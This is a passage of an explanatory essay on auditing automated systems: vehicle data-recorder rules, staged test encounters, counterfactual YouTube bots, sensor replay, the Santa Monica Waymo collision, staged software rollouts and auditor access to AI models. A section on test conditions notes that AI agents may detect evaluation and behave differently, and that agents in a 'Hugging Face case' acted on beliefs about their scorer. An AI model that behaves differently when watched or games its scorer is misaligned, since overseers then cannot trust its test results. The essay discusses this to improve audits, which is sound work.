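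Under the EU's rules, other EU and national laws govern access to the data, though manufacturers must make it possible for transport operators to supply data to the authorities. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* extended the rules for automated parking without changing the list of events.

UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules require a data storage system in every vehicle and continuous monitoring by manufacturers. Guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* distinguishes time-stamped events, such as switching the system on, from continuous data around a trigger such as a collision, including vehicle dynamics and sensor information. An amendment to the draft, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. That window would have included Uber's first radar detection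 of Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The recorder would not save these images when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, unless the event triggers it for another reason.

The draft is also vague about remote staff. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. An auditor needs to know whether a logged message was advice the software could reject or a command it had to follow, because the two imply different decision rules.

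The regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A parallel global regulation covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but Sidley expects the US will almost certainly not copy it into national law.

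Britain is still deciding which records to require and who can access them. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advice from a transport research company, recommends a similar combination of event flags and continuous data, partly to establish who is liable. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the government is considering wider access for insurers. The government's call for evidence closed in March 2026, and the full regime should be in place in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

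| | What the rules cover | Important gaps for an auditor | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Reports of specified crashes | Near-misses, ordinary trips and most of the software's inputs | NHTSA, and the public with redactions |
| EU | 17 kinds of event, with time, place and software version | Detected objects, predictions and uneventful merges | Authorities; access for others depends on EU and national law |
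| UN draft | Events, plus continuous data around triggers | Incidents that trigger no recording | Depends largely on national law |
| UK | Details not yet settled | Depends on the final rules | Under consultation, including access for insurers |

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), an earlier British proposal, recommended that manufacturers of slow driverless shuttles monitor and investigate warning signs as well as collisions, and report regularly to a regulator. It also suggested comparing the shuttles with professional drivers, whose employers already collect reports of collisions and near-misses. Records like these would give auditors information about some of the encounters that crash databases leave out.

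### Staged encounters

Only 3 of 1,000 encounters in an earlier example had both a long gap and a driver speeding up, and the car merged in 2 of them. An auditor would need about 33,000 encounters in ordinary traffic to get 100 of that kind, but a test driver could stage them directly. If the car merged in 60 of the 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for its merge rate would be about 50 to 70 percent, compared with 9 to 99 percent from the original 3 encounters.

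The test driver should flip a coin before each encounter to decide whether to speed up. The driver's move is then independent of the weather, the traffic and the car's hidden internal state, so a difference in the car's behaviour must come from the move. Control engineers call this deliberate disturbance "excitation". Randomising the move doesn't recover an input missing from the log, though. In the two-city example, a tester who randomised the gap in the second city would still get a braking probability of 0.5 at short gaps, averaged over the states of the lead cars' brake lights.

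The EU's rules include scenarios that an auditor could adapt. When someone cuts in front of a driverless car without standing or unbelted passengers, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is a deceleration of 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds to begin emergency braking and τ is 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At a speed difference of 30 km/h the threshold is 0.94 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Below the threshold, the car may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity. An auditor could stage cut-ins just above and just below the threshold to find out where this car's rule changes, which ordinary traffic would rarely show.

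Tests of this kind can show how a car responds, but they are poor at measuring how often rare disasters happen. If a car passes 300 identical tests, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. The EU suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible benchmark for approval. To demonstrate that rate with the same confidence from driving alone, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand cars almost three and a half years of driving day and night.

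Safety limits what testers can stage. They can't ask a child to run out from behind a parked car, so they use dummies on closed tracks. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts at a workshop pointed out that standardised dummies lack the features of different social groups. Dummies also don't hesitate when the car slows down, so tests with them reveal little about how the car negotiates with pedestrians. On public roads, testers can safely speed up or leave a gap, but the people around them haven't agreed to take part.

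### Bots that replace the user

Staging an interaction is easier online. When someone watches partisan videos on YouTube, the log reflects both the person's rule and the recommender's, because each responds to the other. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two rules by replacing the person with a program.

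A study of YouTube's recommendations used the viewing histories of almost 88,000 real users. Several bots, each with its own account, first watched the same sequence of videos from one user's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then continued with the videos that the user had actually chosen. The others, called counterfactual bots, followed fixed rules, such as always playing the "up next" video or picking at random from the sidebar or homepage. Because the bots had identical histories up to that point, any later difference in how partisan their viewing was came from the user's choices, apart from chance variation in what YouTube offered.

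On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than those that copied real people. The difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that consumption mostly reflects people's own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and that any effect the recommender has is moderating.

In a second experiment, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped reflecting the old preference after roughly 30 videos, whatever the earlier history, while the homepage changed more gradually. What a system remembers is an input to its rule, and outsiders can't log it, but the researchers measured how long the memory lasted by tracking changes in the recommendations.

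The design identifies the recommender's effect on a viewer who follows one of these fixed rules. It doesn't identify what YouTube's software is designed to maximise, or how the software would treat a topic that the bots never watched. Bots also can't show how recommendations affect people's opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) later studied this effect in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* by building their own video platform and varying the recommendations that nearly 9,000 participants received. Slanted recommendations had only limited effects on opinions over the short periods they studied.

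### Does the system behave differently in a test?

A staged encounter is useful only if the system applies its usual rule. Software might detect a test track or an account that behaves like a bot, and an AI agent could infer from its prompt that it is being evaluated. The agents in the Hugging Face case acted on beliefs about how their scorer worked. Even without detecting the test, a system can pass for a misleading reason. Kriston and colleagues raise the possibility that a car passes a difficult scenario because an artificial feature of the test changed, not because the car detected the hazard.

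An auditor can check whether the car behaves the same way in staged tests as on the road by including situations that the log already covers. In the first month of the merging table, the car merged in 2 percent of encounters with a short gap and a driver speeding up. If it never merged in 300 staged versions of that encounter, the auditor should be suspicious, since an unchanged rule would produce that result only about 0.2 percent of the time. The staged scene might lack some cue, or the software might have detected the test. If the test results match the log, that is reassuring only about situations the log contains, and the auditor staged the tests mainly to learn about situations it doesn't contain.

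### Running the real software on a recording

A developer can test the car's actual software without driving by replaying recorded sensor data through it, then changing one thing in the recording and running it again. For the Austin incident of 12 January, Waymo could replace the remote agent's "No" with "Yes", or with no answer, and see whether the software would still drive past the bus. This would show whether the car depended on the answer, which no log of the original event can establish.

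A good replay must use the exact software version and start early enough to rebuild what the software had stored. If the software includes random elements, the developer has to run the replay many times. Removing a vehicle from the scene is harder than changing a message, because someone has to fill in what the cameras and laser sensors would have recorded behind it.

Replay is reliable for the car's next decision, but not after the car does something it didn't do in the recording, because the recorded people carry on as before. In the notation of the merging scene, replay changes the car's action A but keeps the human's reaction R from the original encounter. If the car originally waited and the human drove on, a replayed car that merges will be hit by a driver who makes no attempt to avoid it. Conversely, if the human originally braked for a merging car, the human will still brake when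 the replayed car waits, and the next gap will look larger than it would have been.

Simulated road users who react can fix this, but someone has to specify how they react. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart. The automated car in front brakes at 8 m/s², and the simulated driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay. They collide only if the delay is longer than 1 second. Two simulations that assume different delays could therefore run identical driving software and produce opposite results on whether its braking is safe. Kriston and colleagues list the lack of behavioural models for different kinds of road user among the gaps in the research.

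Auditors should report how the result varies across plausible models of the other drivers, and test those models on encounters that weren't used to build them. Even a well-tested model describes only how people react to the cars they have met so far. The EU requires manufacturers to show that their simulations agree with physical tests, and doesn't accept simulation in place of the physical tests it prescribes.

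### The Santa Monica collision

The outcome of a dispute about a real collision can depend on a simulated human. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a collision in Santa Monica, California, where an empty Waymo car struck a 9-year-old student near an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The student got out on the far side of the last vehicle, moved towards its front, and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

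Waymo said that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account contains no impact speed or assessment of Waymo's comparison.

A rough calculation shows what the claim depends on. Suppose the car and the human both brake at 8 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The modelled human therefore starts braking 2 metres later, which at 17 mph is about a quarter of a second. That is a believable advantage for software over a person. (If the model's human also brakes less hard, the difference in reaction time is smaller still.)

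However, the calculation assumes that the human approaches at the same speed as Waymo's car. Stopping from 12 mph takes about 1.8 metres. If the same human had been driving at that speed when the student appeared at the same distance, they would have stopped just short of her, as long as Waymo's car took at least a few hundredths of a second to react. We can't tell from the model's reaction time whether a careful person would have driven that slowly past a school at drop-off time, so Waymo's car could have braked faster than any human and still have approached too fast.

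The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB hasn't published the car's speed inside the school zone.

To check Waymo's claim, an outsider would need:

- the times when the student became visible, when the software detected her and when the brakes began to act
- the car's speed from the turn until it stopped
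- the human model's code and settings, including the speed it assumed
- the speeds of human drivers on that street at drop-off time

The outsider could measure the last item with a roadside camera, but the rest has to come from Waymo or from investigators. The same records would show how the car performs against the EU's formula, which doesn't apply in California. At 17 mph, the formula's threshold for avoiding a pedestrian is about 0.9 seconds. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January, and the NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

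### New software as an experiment

Each software release is a kind of experiment. If the car's behaviour changes while the traffic stays the same, the release is the obvious explanation. A release changes the car's equation but not the drivers' equations, so an auditor who simply compares encounters before and after it often learns more about how people react to the car than about its rule. To learn about the rule, the auditor has to compare what the two versions do given the same inputs.

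Other things also change around a release. Schools close for the summer, the fleet expands into new streets, and the company may give its remote staff new instructions. The reporting rules can change too. According to NHTSA, the amended crash-reporting order took effect on 16 June 2025, so a drop in reported minor crashes that summer could have come from the order's new damage threshold.

A gradual rollout helps, because old and new versions then drive at the same time. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus fix. Suppose a company updates half its cars first, and these are the violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses (the numbers are invented):

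| | Before the rollout | During the rollout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with the new version | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Cars still on the old version | 10 | 7 | −3 |

The violation rate fell by 3 even in cars without the update, perhaps because the schools moved their stops, so the best estimate of the update's effect is a reduction of 3, not 6. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which is most credible if the company chose the first cars at random. If the company started in a city with easy streets, the comparison could be misleading.

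Other drivers generally can't tell which version a car is running, so both groups of cars meet the same mix of behaviour. That makes the comparison fair, but it misses part of the eventual effect. If the new version yields more readily, drivers may not learn to push in until every car has it, so the rollout will have measured the new rule in traffic still adapted mostly to the old one.

Even a perfectly randomised rollout measures only the combined effect of all the changes in a release. To find out which changes mattered, the auditor needs a list of them and a way to switch each one on separately. Public data usually can't support any of these comparisons, because companies may withhold the software version from published crash reports.

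### From queries to resident evaluators

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them send a system inputs and read its outputs. They distinguish it from white-box access, which includes a model's weights and internal activity, and outside-the-box access, which covers information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

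An auditor who can query the merging software can settle many of the questions that a log leaves open, by varying one input at a time and trying situations that never occurred. But queries are inefficient at finding rare exceptions. Suppose a rule has 30 yes-or-no inputs and behaves dangerously for a single combination. There are about a billion combinations, so a million random queries would have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the dangerous one. An auditor with the code might find the exception by reading the code. If the rule is a neural network, an auditor with its weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the output towards danger, and search in that direction.

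White-box access makes the rule identifiable in a strict sense, because anyone with the complete software can compute its action for any input. The rule may still be hard to understand, since a large model has billions of weights and methods for interpreting them can give incomplete or wrong explanations. Documents help explain design choices. Investigators in the Uber case needed to know that engineers had deliberately programmed the one-second delay in hard braking, and why.

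Developers worry that wider access will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through restricted interfaces or on the developer's premises, under legal agreements. The EU already does something similar for driverless vehicles. A manufacturer must give the approval authority a list of every input the system senses and how each one affects its behaviour. The manufacturer keeps more confidential safety analyses. The authority has the right to inspect these, for example at the manufacturer's engineering offices, but a school district whose cameras filmed a violation does not.

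AI companies have recently begun to give evaluators access for longer periods. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that the company had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

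| Type of access | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Varying inputs and testing new situations | Rare exceptions are hard to find, and the copy may differ from the deployed system |
| Code, weights and documents | Guiding the search and tracing behaviour to its source | Needs expertise, and a snapshot can go out of date |
| Resident evaluators | Following changes and preserving evidence while a system is still running | Depends on the agreed scope and on evaluators staying independent |

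The main advantage of a resident evaluator may be timing. METR couldn't rerun the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had already deactivated it. An evaluator inside the company at the time could have asked OpenAI to keep a working copy for tests. Whether OpenAI would have kept one depends on their agreement, since a right to inspect a system doesn't necessarily include a right to stop the developer from switching it off or to run experiments on the developer's computers.
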